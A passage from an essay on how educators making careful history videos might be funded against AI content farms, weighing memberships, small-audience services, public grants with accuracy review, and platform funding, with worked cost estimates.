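Educators can sell memberships without waiting for platforms or record labels to change anything. The example educator needs 228 members at $5 a month to cover her loss. If her 400,000 loyal views come from 100,000 people, about one in 440 has to join. Kahlil Greene pays for his fact-checking this way, although fewer than 5% of his followers subscribe.

Members pay creators they trust and can stop paying if they lose that trust, and some will write in about mistakes. Memberships therefore protect accuracy better than payment by views, but only when members can notice errors. Members may also want to hear that their ancestors were heroes. Content farms can sell memberships too, as the makers of AI-generated women already do on Fanvue.

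Very small communities may have too few people to support a channel through memberships. A history channel in a language with 5,000 speakers would need one speaker in 22 to join. Running a separate service for a small audience is harder still. Juniper Stream, a Nashville music service that pays by listening time and bans AI-generated music, has six artists and between 60 and 100 subscribers, according to ArtistDirect's *Nashville-Based Juniper Stream Aims to Redefine Music Streaming with Listening-Time Payouts* (2026). At $10 a month each, 100 subscribers would bring in $1,000 a month, half the cost of one careful film. Houghton doubts that many listeners will pay for music outside the big apps, and the same is probably true of history audiences.

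If the educator puts her best films behind a paywall, people who can't pay are left with the farm's version. Keeping them free benefits everyone, but only a few people pay, so she will earn less than the films are worth to the community.

### Grants and public money

A grant can pay for fact-checking, the part of the work that AI has not made cheap. Governments already fund media that advertisers neglect. Canada's Local Journalism Initiative began with C$50 million over five years for reporting on underserved communities. In the United States, the Corporation for Public Broadcasting passed federal money to Black Public Media, which funds films about Black life. Congress took back $1.1 billion from the corporation in July 2025, and the corporation has since closed. These programmes show that public money can reach small audiences and that a hostile legislature can stop it within months. They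 don't show whether funded work is more accurate, which would require comparing it with unfunded work on the same subjects.

Content farms can use software to apply to a fund as easily as they use it to make videos. Reading 600 applications at twenty minutes each would take 200 hours, which at $30 an hour would cost $6,000, the price of three careful films. The fund could save most of this by considering only applicants whom a local library, church or historical society recommends, but newcomers without such contacts would find it harder to get funding.

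It could also hold back half the grant until a reviewer has checked the finished film. If 10 of a script's 50 factual claims are invented, a reviewer who checks 5 claims at random has about a 69% chance of finding at least one invented claim, and checking 10 raises that to about 92%. This is the only design here that tests accuracy directly. The review takes perhaps a few hours per film and needs someone who knows the subject, who in a small community may be the applicant's friend or rival. Public funders may also prefer an official version of a contested past, which is a particular worry for diaspora news when the money comes from the government that people left.

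Platforms could pay for this themselves. One $2,000 film a month on each of sixty subjects would cost $1.44 million a year, less than 0.01% of what YouTube pays out. YouTube would gain some goodwill but hardly any extra advertising, so it would probably act only if regulators or advertisers asked it to.
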